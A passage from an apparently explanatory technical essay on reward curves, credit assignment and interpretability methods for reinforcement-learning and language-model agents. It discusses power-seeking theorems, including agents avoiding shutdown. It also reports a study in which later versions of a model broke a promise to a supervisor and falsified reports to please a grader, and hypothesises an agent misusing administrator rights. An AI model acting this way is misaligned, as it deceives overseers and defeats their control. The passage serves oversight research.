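With many reward types, the list of differences gets hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a "minimal sufficient explanation". Suppose the differences are +6, +3, +1, −4 and −3. The smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages, which total 7, is +6 and +3. The method also lists the smallest set of disadvantages that makes both of those advantages necessary. Here that set is −4 and −3, because +6 alone can't outweigh their total of 7.

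The separate values must all describe the same policy, as they must when we split a value by time. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that an earlier method, HRA, can fail because it calculates the value for each reward type as if the agent will act to maximise that type alone. In their grid world, the HRA agent reached the cell directly below a treasure and then kept walking into a wall. Its value for gold was based on collecting gold next, and its value for treasure was based on collecting the treasure next. Taking the treasure would end the episode, while walking into the wall seemed to keep both rewards available, so the agent overvalued staying where it was and got neither. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update the value for every type using the action with the highest total value across types, and they prove that the values converge correctly when the agent stores them in a table.

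People seem to find this kind of split useful. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two user studies that combined it with summaries of how the agent behaves in decisive situations. The reward split generally helped more in working out an agent's priorities, though the summaries helped when the agent's preferences differed only slightly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several other projects that combine reward splitting with other explanation methods. The main drawback is that someone has to define the reward types. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* notes that earlier methods either needed this prior knowledge of the environment or performed worse without it.

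The split by source can also be combined with the split by time. Ruggeri and colleagues give a formula that forecasts each reward type at each delay, then adds the types to get the usual reward curve. For the tool, we would see ordinary reward stop at once and tool reward start at step 10.

Event forecasts help when acquiring something brings no reward in itself. In one taxi position, Ruggeri and colleagues compared moving south, the better action, with moving east. After moving south, the taxi most likely picks up its passenger at step 2 and drops them off at step 7. After moving east, it refuels first. The running total is higher for south from step 2 onwards, and the gap is clear by step 29. The forecasts show that the taxi would get fuel after moving east, and the difference curve shows that this would not make east the better move within the 30 steps.

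As with the key and the door, though, separate forecasts of refuelling and drop-off don't show that drop-off depends on refuelling. We could record in the state whether the taxi has refuelled, and forecast "drop-off after refuelling" and "drop-off without refuelling" as separate events. Even then, we would have to change the environment, for example by emptying the fuel pump, to find out whether the taxi needed the fuel.

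### What a finite curve misses

A payoff can come too late for the separate entries and appear only in the tail bin. If the forecaster has only 25 separate entries, that part of the tool's difference curve adds up to −3.2 at γ = 0.99, but the two tail bins differ by +8.6, so the payoff that makes the trip worthwhile must come after step 25. A large difference between tail bins is a good reason to extend the curve.

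A gain can also be too small to see at any one step. Suppose a different tool raises reward by 0.02 per step forever. At γ = 0.999, its discounted gains total 19.8, and the agent loses about 10 while fetching it. An error of 0.05 in each entry would hide the individual gains. Adding up many entries helps if the errors are independent, but an upward bias of 0.02 in every entry for one action would look the same as the tool's benefit.

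Rare payoffs may be missing from the forecaster's training data. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 points is worth 10 points on average, as much as the whole undiscounted gain from the first tool. But if the forecaster learned from 500 trips, there is a 61% chance that none of them included the payoff. A payoff towards a goal that the training reward leaves out would not appear in the curve at all.

### Tracing a reward back to its cause

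A reward curve starts from an action and shows when the reward will come. We can also start from a reward and look for the action that caused it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) does this to help agents learn from delayed rewards. It trains a neural network with memory to read an episode step by step and predict its total reward. Whenever the prediction changes, it gives that step a new reward equal to the change.

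In the ideal case, the new reward for step t is

q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where q is the value under the original rewards, without discounting. Each action then receives its credit straight away, and the expected future reward is zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving reward around within an episode in this way leaves the best policies unchanged, as long as each episode's total stays the same.

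Suppose the worker gets all its wages in one payment after step 50, and sets out for the tool half of the time. The tool is in the shed on 80% of trips. The wages are 60 with the tool, 50 for ordinary work throughout, and 40 if the agent makes the trip and finds nothing. A perfect predictor would start at 53 and then change as follows:

| Event | New prediction | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts ordinary work | 50 | −3 |
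| Agent sets out for the tool | 56 | +3 |
| Agent finds the tool | 60 | +4 |
| Agent finds an empty shed | 40 | −16 |

A reward curve for this task would show only a spike at the end. The credits also mark when the agent gets the tool, so they are useful for finding possible instrumental payoffs.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a task with the same early loss and late gain. The right first two moves lose 50 points immediately and bring 150 at the end of the episode, while any other opening gains 50 immediately. Later moves are random and make no difference. RUDDER learned the right opening much faster than the alternatives they tried, and its advantage grew with the delay. Its results on Atari were more mixed. It ended with higher average scores than an ordinary PPO agent in 29 of 52 games and lower scores in 23, though it clearly improved scores in four games the team had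 selected for their delayed rewards.

They warn that the network struggles with very long sequences and that it can create misleading rewards. The credits can also mislead anyone who uses them as an explanation, because the network learns what predicts reward, which may not be what causes it. If a badge always lies beside the tool and the agent always picks up the badge first, the badge could get the credit, and removing the badge would reveal the mistake.

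Two later methods calculate this credit differently. Align-RUDDER, from the same group, finds the important steps by lining up a few successful demonstrations. Counterfactual contribution analysis, from 2023, estimates whether the agent would still have reached a reward if it had acted differently, which is closer to what an experimenter learns by removing the badge.

### Why many goals favour the same means

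The tool is useful for one job, but money, access and continued operation are useful for many. The idea that agents with very different goals would therefore pursue some of the same means goes by the name of instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. They define the power of a state as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

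where R(s) is the reward for being in the state, V*(s) is its value under the best policy, and E averages over many possible reward functions. A state has a lot of power if an agent that starts there can do well at many different goals.

Suppose an agent can shut down for good or walk into a hallway. From the hallway, it can enter either of two rooms and stay there. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hallway has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

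Turner and colleagues then work out which actions are best for most reward functions. They take any reward function and count all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose the rewards per step for shutdown and the two rooms are 1, 2 and 3, in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six arrangements. In the other four, one of the rooms does, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward would avoid shutdown.

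The main theorem generalises this result. When γ = 1, optimal policies tend to lead towards larger sets of possible end states. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving leaves thousands of outcomes available, so staying alive is optimal under most reward functions. A second result holds for every γ but requires a strict symmetry, in which the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after the other.

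Turner and colleagues assume a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, and the best possible policy. They show that more power is not always better. In one small example with random rewards, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with 2/3, yet northeast is the best choice with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3, because going north is a detour for most goals. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the theory to partly observed environments and to agents that do not act optimally.

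### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these results do not support the claim that AI systems would seize power from humanity. Something can be useful for many of an agent's goals without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money is useful for almost anything, but most people would not rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law. And an agent that keeps its options open need not want to control anyone. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering humans could remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

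A second objection is that counting states may not show what agents will do. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. It might do nothing there but count sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the ordinary world has two, the best state is in Dreamland for 98% of the arrangements. The theorem would then predict that most agents go there and stay. If they would, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. I think the objection succeeds against any argument that relies on the count alone, since the count depends on how finely someone divides the world into states.

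Thorstad also points out that a real agent pursues its own goals, not rearranged versions of them. Someone who values helping a stranger at 1 and robbing them at −100 is unlikely to have ended up with those values swapped. Turner and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that their count gives every arrangement equal weight, while designers try to choose good reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but notes that an agent's options often have no clear ranking by power, in which case the theory makes no prediction.

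Given these objections, nobody can use the theorems to decide what a particular difference curve shows, though they still hold as statements about many reward functions.

### Varying the reward function

The theory does make a prediction about a set of difference curves. Suppose that the hallway pays nothing and that shutdown and the two rooms pay 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Each row of this table covers two of the six arrangements:

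| Shutdown pays | Better room pays | Difference curve, hallway minus shutdown | Hallway is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1, then +2 at every step | γ is above 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | −2, then +1 at every step | γ is above 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | −3, then −1 at every step | never |

At γ = 0.3, the agent shuts down in all six cases. It walks into the hallway in two cases at γ = 0.5 and in four at γ = 0.9. So when an action keeps useful options open, the later gain should appear under many reward functions, though its size and source will vary, and more of the totals should turn positive as γ rises. When an action serves only one goal, the gain should disappear if the reward moves elsewhere. For example, flying up to the chest no longer helps the drone if the treasure is somewhere else.

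To test this, an experimenter would train a separate agent for each reward function and compare the same two actions each time. Calculating new curves from the old agent's behaviour would underestimate the value of keeping options open, because that agent would still walk to the room that used to give the most reward. There seems to be no published test of this kind using learned reward curves. The test would take little compute in a small grid world, where the experimenter could also calculate the true curves to check the results.

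## Checking that the value estimate drives the agent's choices

A critic's reward curve shows what the critic predicts, but the policy may choose its actions for other reasons. Suppose the agent that maintains a company's servers asks for administrator rights, and its critic correctly predicts extra reward forty steps later. The policy might have made the request only because similar requests brought quick approval during training. In that case, a supervisor would be wrong to conclude from the curve, even though it is accurate, that the agent asked in order to get the later reward.

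### Where the curve comes from

How much a curve reveals about a choice depends on its source.

| Source of the curve | What the curve describes | Effect on the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Split values that the agent acts on | The agent's own forecast | Their total determines the action |
| Critic that helped to train the policy | The critic's forecast | Shaped the policy in training, but has no effect afterwards |
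| Critic fitted later to a frozen policy | What the policy's actions lead to | None |
| Probe on internal activity | Information present in the network | Unknown until someone alters that activity |

The Atari students that Towers and colleagues trained take the action whose predicted rewards have the highest total, so the numbers in their curves determine what they do, but only through that total. If an error moved 0.5 from the entry for step 3 to the entry for step 30, the student would take the same action, so its choices don't confirm that it predicts rewards at the right steps.

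AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, also uses value estimates during play, when it searches possible moves and compares the values of the resulting positions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that a random value output would make AlphaZero's moves almost random, whereas a policy output that gave every move equal probability would only somewhat weaken its play.

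In PPO and other actor-critic methods, deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's actions. The policy learned from the critic's estimates, so the two will often agree, but they don't have to. Even AlphaZero's training objective scores moves and values separately, so its network can favour a winning move while rating the position as lost, as *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) points out. The paper proposes picking some moves with the policy output and others with the value output, at random, so that training pushes the two to agree. A designer who wanted a critic's curve to describe the policy could try this.

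A critic fitted to a policy after the policy has been frozen makes its own predictions, separate from any the agent makes. If the critic's curve shows a reward forty steps ahead, that is no evidence that the agent predicted that reward.

A probe is a small model that someone trains to read a quantity, such as the reward due in thirty steps, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses that information. (The mice's neurons had measurable discount factors too, with no clear link to how the mice licked.)

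### Comparing forecasts with real runs

The simplest check is to force the agent's first action in the state under study and compare the undiscounted curve with the average rewards over many runs. If a reward of 1 arrives at some delay in 10% of runs, estimating that rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 runs. The curve should also meet the shift-consistency condition, which one can test on single steps.

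A curve can fail this comparison and still drive the agent's choices. For example, the blackjack player acted on its forecasts even though they overestimated its risk of going bust.

A critic can also estimate the value of situations accurately and still be useless for comparing actions. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) examined a robot-control model that predicts what would follow from each of several candidate actions. After fine-tuning on the robot's own runs, the correlation between the model's value estimates and actual returns across states rose from −0.06 to between 0.68 and 0.80. But among the candidate actions in a single situation, the correlation between value and outcome stayed between −0.05 and 0.05. The predicted futures did contain information about which candidate would work, but the value estimates didn't reflect it.

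One likely reason is that the situation explains most of the return. A robot that has already grasped the cup will probably succeed whichever candidate action it picks, and a critic can learn this without learning anything about the candidates. A check against real runs should therefore test the difference curve for two actions as well as each action's own curve.

### Planting a known horizon

A more demanding test uses agents whose planning horizon the experimenter already knows. One could train agents to maximise only the next 5, 10, 20 or 40 rewards, hand them to an analyst without the labels, and see whether the analyst recovers each agent's horizon. The tasks must include choices that depend on the horizon, or all the agents will behave alike.

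The experimenter can also deliberately create a mismatch between critic and policy. Suppose a policy learns with γ = 0.9, while an extra critic, which has no influence on it, learns to evaluate the same policy with γ = 0.99. The agent can take 10 points now or start down a path that leads to 30 points twenty steps later. At γ = 0.9, the 30 points are worth only 3.6 now, so the policy takes the 10. The extra critic's estimate for the path is 24.5, so an analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the agent favours the path.

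Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also trained a known property into models, but to test a different measurement. Their method is meant to measure whose preferences a language model follows when its users, its developer and its grader (the automated process that scores its answers in training) disagree. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one for each party, and checked whether the method could identify which party each version had been trained to please.

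The method fine-tunes two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents describe a grader that prefers a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. If both copies write code in the style that their grader supposedly prefers, the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference at a time. Each planted model changed its style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, because it inferred that the party it had learned to please would share that preference. Describing two parties with opposing preferences fixed this. On short Python tasks, every comparison then favoured the party that the model had learned to please. For the grader-pleasing model, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed its rate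 of using one style by 81 percentage points.

On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and separate tests showed that this version had learned its target least well. That explanation is plausible, and a planted horizon needs its own check for the same reason. Training an agent to look 20 steps ahead doesn't guarantee that it will, so the experimenter should first confirm that it responds to rewards delayed by 15 steps and ignores those delayed by 25.

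### Changing the forecast inside the network

If a distant forecast drives a choice, changing the forecast should change the choice. When the policy and the critic are separate networks, no edit to the critic can affect a trained agent's actions. When they share internal layers, researchers can look for a pattern of activity that raises the forecast at a particular delay, add it to those layers and check whether the policy changes.

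The size of the effect is also informative. At γ = 0.99, an extra reward of 1 at a delay of 30 steps is worth 0.74 now. Adding this reward to the forecast for the weaker of two actions should reverse the choice if their estimated values differ by 0.5, but not if they differ by 0.9.

Bush and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the plans of their Sokoban agent. They designed levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal, made 200 levels of each of two types using rotations and reflections, and confirmed that the agent took the short route by default. They then edited the agent's internal activity by adding the pattern that a probe associated with "never goes here" on squares along the short route, and the pattern for the long route's first move at the start of that route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

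| What the edit concerned | Probe's patterns | Random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so a single random pattern would have been a poor comparison.

These edits changed plans, meaning sequences of moves. The same experiment on reward forecasts would need an extra control, because a pattern that raises a forecast might also push the agent directly towards one button. Testing the agent on mirror-image levels can reveal this, since the same distant reward should favour left in one version and right in the other.

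### Moving the reward

An experimenter can also move the distant reward in the environment and see whether the critic's forecast and the policy both follow it.

| | Policy follows the reward | Policy doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast follows** | The forecast may drive the choice | The policy acts on something else |
| **Forecast doesn't follow** | The policy uses information the critic lacks | Both learned a stand-in for the reward |

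CoinRun, a simple platform game, illustrates the last case. The agent starts at the left of each level and normally finds a coin at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained on these levels ran to the end even when the coin was in the middle, and usually ignored the coin. Training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make an agent collect them wherever they appeared.

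*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the critic in the same game had gone wrong in a different way from the policy. Its values favoured the wall at the end of the level. A policy that maximised those values would have stayed at the wall or come back after passing it, but this policy did neither. The critic's forecast was therefore a poor guide to both the coin and the agent's behaviour.

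Even if the value estimate and the agent's choices both follow the reward, the policy may be reacting to the sight of the coin without using any forecast. Changing the forecast inside the network while leaving the coin in place would test whether the forecast affects the agent's choices.

### The training reward and the agent's goal

These checks all concern the reward the critic learned to predict, which may not be what the agent pursues. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that agents trained by reinforcement learning often don't adopt their reward as a goal, especially outside the training environment.

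*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a game in which an agent earns reward only for opening chests, which requires keys. An agent could instead learn to value the keys themselves. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals produce similar behaviour, because nearly every key is worth fetching. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that values keys makes long detours to collect more than it can use.

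A critic trained on the chest reward would assign value to a key only as a means to a chest. If each chest takes one key, the difference curve for fetching a fourth key in a level with 3 chests would show only the value lost to the detour. An agent that fetches the key anyway is either making a mistake or pursuing something that the training reward leaves out. If it repeatedly makes the same kind of choice despite the loss shown by its own curve, in levels where it otherwise plays well, a different goal is a better explanation than a mistake.

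The critic's curve also ends where the training episode ends. If training treats the end of each working day as the end of an episode, no forecast can include rewards from the next morning. An agent that wanted administrator rights for something three weeks later would have the same curve as one that wanted them for tonight's repair. Adding more entries to the curve wouldn't help, because the critic was never trained on rewards from those later weeks.

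An agent can also pursue the reward more closely than its designers would like. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with another party. How they sided in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others.

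They then made honesty the subject of the conflict. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the percentages of runs in which it did so:

| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described the developer's leadership as wanting the opposite of the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. After fine-tuning on either set of documents, the early version broke its promise less often than it had before any fine-tuning, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. The gap between the two conditions is therefore more meaningful than either figure alone.

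A critic trained on the grader's scores might describe the choices of a model like the late version fairly well while the model believes that a grader is present. But some models could want approval for its own sake, and others could want it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these motives, and neither would a reward curve from training, although a model waiting for influence has a much longer planning horizon.

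### Independent evidence of look-ahead

Studies of networks' internal activity provide a cross-check, because they can show whether a network represents events that haven't happened yet.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network without the search program that normally accompanies it. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. Each has one best line of play, which begins with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

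Researchers ran the network on a puzzle and replaced its activity on one square of the board with activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this on the square where the player's second move would land, the probability of the correct first move fell. The average drop in one layer was 1.88 in log odds, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The average drop for the most sensitive of the unrelated squares was 0.55.

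They also found a part of the network that often carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. About 1.5 million numbers control the flow of information between squares, and setting just one of them to zero in this part could lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the player's next move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy.

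Jenner and colleagues chose hard tactical puzzles because the network was likely to look ahead in them, so their figures don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that look-ahead varies a lot with the position. In some positions, the same network processed information about the board up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play.

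Look-ahead can also occur without determining the move. Sandmann and colleagues found the same signs of it in 8,648 puzzles where the network identified the winning move and then dropped it. The late layers shifted the choice toward safer moves, and steering the network against that shift recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Leela's training procedure would have put 93.1% of the weight on the correct move, so the training objective wasn't at fault.

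In one of these puzzles, the value output gave the player a 20% chance of winning from the current position. It gave 99.5% for the position after the correct rook sacrifice and predicted a probable loss after every other move. The policy, however, put 53% on a quiet king move and 32% on the sacrifice. Someone who checked only the value of the current position would have missed this conflict, because a low chance of winning seems consistent with a doubtful move. To find such a disagreement between a critic and a policy, one has to value the position after each possible action.

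In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found something close to a planning horizon inside a Sokoban agent of the same type as Bush and colleagues'. They identified 59 groups of units, which they call path channels, that store where the agent and the boxes will go. Some predict movements well up to about 10 steps ahead. Others predict movements from beyond 10 steps to the end of the episode, and store the later push when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions.

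Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. They could also make the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases by editing the channels for box movements.

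A reward curve for such an agent should be consistent with its path channels. If a choice depends on a reward 30 steps away, the long-term channels should already contain the pushes that lead to it. If they don't, the agent may be relying on a stored value, as in the corridor. But an agent with a short look-ahead can still have a long curve. For example, Leela's value output predicts the result of the whole game, which is usually much more than seven moves away.

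### What behaviour alone can establish

An outside evaluator may have no access to the network. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what such an evaluator can predict about an agent's choices in a new environment. They assume that the agent picks the best action according to its own model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the evaluator watched the agent.

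Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Of all patients, 40% are in that range and do well on A, while 20% are in that range and do well on B. A second drug will now put everyone's blood pressure in that range.

The data don't show how the other 60% would respond to the drug. The AI might believe that A would help none of them and B would help all of them, in which case B would succeed in 80% of patients and A in 40%. It might equally believe the reverse, which gives 100% for A and 20% for B. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

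Prediction is easier when conditions are more familiar. If 90% of patients had already been in the range, and 80% of all patients were in the range and did well on A, while 20% were in the range and did well on B, then A would succeed in at least 80% of patients and B in at most 30%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose A. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out nothing if the agent learns that something has changed and the observer has no information about how.

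They also consider an agent that pursues a proxy for the reward that the observer sees. Some weaker predictions still hold if the observer can assume that the proxy is closely related to that reward. If the observer can assume nothing about the relationship, the agent could prefer any action in the new environment, however well it behaved in the old one.

Behaviour reveals more when the observer knows the agent's goal. Levine explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that an observer can recover an agent's model of the world from the points at which it switches choices. Suppose treatment A can cure only one type of patient and B only the other, and the agent can't tell which type it is treating. If it switches from B to A once A's type makes up 25% of patients, it must estimate that A works three times as often on A's type as B does on B's type. Finding γ by raising a late reward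 until the agent chooses it uses the same idea.

That theorem covers single decisions whose effects don't feed into later ones, so it doesn't apply to fetching a key. A later theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers agents that can achieve many multi-stage goals. It shows how to recover the agent's estimates of what each action leads to, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of stages in the goals.

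An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal generally can't infer both the goal and the agent's model from its behaviour, because many combinations of the two produce the same actions. An agent that gives up 10 points to obtain a password might expect a 50% chance of using it for something worth a little over 20 points, or a 1% chance of using it for something worth a little over 1,000. A supervisor would want to treat these two cases very differently, but couldn't distinguish them by watching the agent obtain the password.

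## Applying the method to language-model agents

In each turn, a language-model agent writes a message, such as a search query, a command or a reply, and then reads the response. The model is the agent's policy, and it gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Many of these agents have no value estimates, which is the first difficulty in applying the method to them.

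### Training with and without a critic

Many developers train language models with group-relative methods, which need no critic. The best known, GRPO, has the model attempt the same prompt several times. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of every token in the above-average attempts and lowers it for tokens in the others.

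If two of eight attempts succeed, for example, each token in the successes gets a score of +1.73 and each token in the failures gets −0.58. Nothing predicts how a half-finished attempt will turn out. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for training without a critic: a critic as large as the model takes up a lot of memory, and training it can be unstable. Even an agent trained with a critic doesn't need one to write its messages, so developers have little reason to keep or release the critic, and an outside evaluator will usually have only the policy.

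Several groups brought critics back in 2026. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first studied why conventional critics perform badly. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to estimate how likely a fixed model was to solve a maths problem, given a partly written solution. The large critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and accuracy varied sharply between random seeds. Their alternative is a generative critic, which reasons in words about the partial solution before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its accuracy improved more reliably with size.

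The generative critic's prompt also describes the model it is judging, including its size and recent success rate, because value depends on the policy as well as the state. Even GPT-5 was a poor critic when it had too little information about that model. A generative critic's written reasons could help explain a reward curve, but they are a second model's prediction of what the agent will do, so they share the drawback of any forecaster fitted from outside the agent.

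*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives one critic two outputs. One estimates the value before each turn, with γ = 0.95 per turn, and the other estimates it before each token, with γ = 1. The critic starts as a copy of the first two layers of the agent's original network. In text simulations of household chores and online shopping, agents trained with this small critic succeeded more often than those trained with a full 28-layer critic. However, the small critic is less useful for interpretation because it has no access to anything the agent computes in its later layers.

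The two outputs give a simple way to estimate when a reward will arrive. Suppose the only reward is 1 for success at the end of the task. Just before a turn, the token output gives the chance of success, say 0.80, and the turn output gives the same chance discounted by 0.95 for each remaining turn, say 0.62. The ratio is 0.775, or about 0.95⁵, which puts the predicted success about five turns away. This is the two-discount calculation from earlier, and its assumption of a single reward holds here by design. A 10% error in either value would change the estimate by about two turns.

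A difference curve also requires a critic that can compare actions. As seen with the robot-control model, a critic can predict returns well overall without ranking alternative actions reliably. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) examines whether language agents' critics have this problem.

### Tokens, turns or stages

The obvious time unit for an Atari agent's reward curve is the game step. For a language-model agent, it could be a token, a turn or a stage of the task.

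Suppose a task takes eight turns of 500 tokens each. If each entry in a forty-entry curve covered one token, the curve would span less than a tenth of the first turn. Discounting by token also shrinks distant rewards too much. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward 4,000 tokens away keeps only a few billionths of a billionth of its weight, whereas the same γ applied per turn leaves 92% after eight turns. Chen and colleagues avoid this discounting problem by not discounting between tokens.

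Turns are a better default, because the agent's environment responds only when a message is complete. There is also some evidence that critics' value estimates vary more between turns than within them. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed a critic's values over 2,048 runs of a search agent, totalling 16,323 turns. In the median run, differences between turn averages made up 89.5% of the variance in value. Variance between turns exceeded variance within turns in 93.8% of runs.

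These figures come from a single training run, and they don't show that the values jump when a new turn starts. Even if a value rose at a steady rate, cutting the run into eight equal pieces would put 98% of the variance between the pieces. The two runs that Ren and colleagues plot are better evidence of jumps, since the values stay fairly level within turns and change sharply at some of the boundaries.

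One turn might take a second while another starts a job that runs overnight, so a curve by turn should also show clock time. Stages such as "find the fault", "get access" and "apply the repair" are easier for a supervisor to read, and they allow comparisons between agents that take different numbers of turns. But someone has to define the stages and decide when each one ends. It seems sensible to collect the data by turn and group the turns into stages afterwards.

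### When the only reward comes at the end

Ren and colleagues train with one undiscounted reward, given when the task ends. The reward curve for such an agent is a single spike at the last turn, or a hump if the finishing time is uncertain. It shows when the agent will probably finish and how likely it is to succeed, but not how it will do the task. The usual formula for the discount horizon doesn't help either, because it gives an infinite horizon when there is no discounting.

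The way round this is to forecast events, as Ruggeri and colleagues did for the taxi. For the agent that maintains a company's servers, forecasts for two possible next turns might look like this:

| Event | Agent asks for administrator rights | Agent carries on without them |
|---|---|---|
| Repair succeeds | 90% | 70% |
| Agent uses the rights for the repair | 85% | 0% |
| Agent uses the rights after the repair | 40% | 0% |

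If the reward is 1 for a successful repair, the reward curves show only the top row. The bottom row has no effect on the reward, even though it is what the supervisor most needs to know. To forecast the bottom row, an experimenter would have to let the runs continue after the repair.

Tan and colleagues' method could help choose the events. After a successful run, they add the outcome to the model's prompt and measure the probability of each action the model took. Actions that score above the run's average get extra credit. With this change, the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter agent on simulated household chores rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4%. The high-scoring turns are reasonable candidates for a list of important events, but they need checking because a routine command that is always easy to predict could also score well. The method compares each action with the run's other actions,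 not with the same action's probability before the outcome was known.

### Value signals inside the model

An agent without a critic may still carry information about value in its internal activity. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) replaces the separate critic used in training with a small probe that estimates the expected reward for a prompt from the model's activity.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for signs of temporal-difference learning in Llama 3 70B. The model played a simple game in which it chose left or right twice and received a reward only after the second choice. It played 100 games of 30 rounds each, with random moves in the first seven rounds, and could learn only from the record in its prompt. A simulated learner that took later rewards into account matched the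 model's choices better than one that considered only the immediate reward.

The researchers then broke the model's activity down into simpler features. One feature, a little before the middle of the network, had a correlation of 0.58 with the simulated learner's temporal-difference error. When they switched it off, the model played worse and its choices became less similar to the simulated learner's. Switching off an unrelated feature did not reduce this similarity. This is good evidence that the model used something like a value error, but the reward was never more than two choices away, so we can conclude little about long horizons from this experiment.

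In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for similar signals in models solving maths and other problems. Their probe estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and it worked almost as well with less than 1% of the network's activity as with all of it. They call the units it relied on "value neurons". A second small group, the "dopamine neurons", tracks how the chance of success changes from one paragraph to the next.

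When Xu and colleagues silenced the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a maths test fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged across the four layers they tested. Accuracy was 74.6% when they silenced random neurons instead. They also tested factual recall in one layer, where it changed much less than reasoning did. They call this evidence preliminary. The selected neurons may overlap with unusually active ones, and silencing those could damage reasoning whatever they represent.

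None of these signals has a date attached, but since researchers train the probes themselves, they could train one for each future turn.

### How far ahead language models compute

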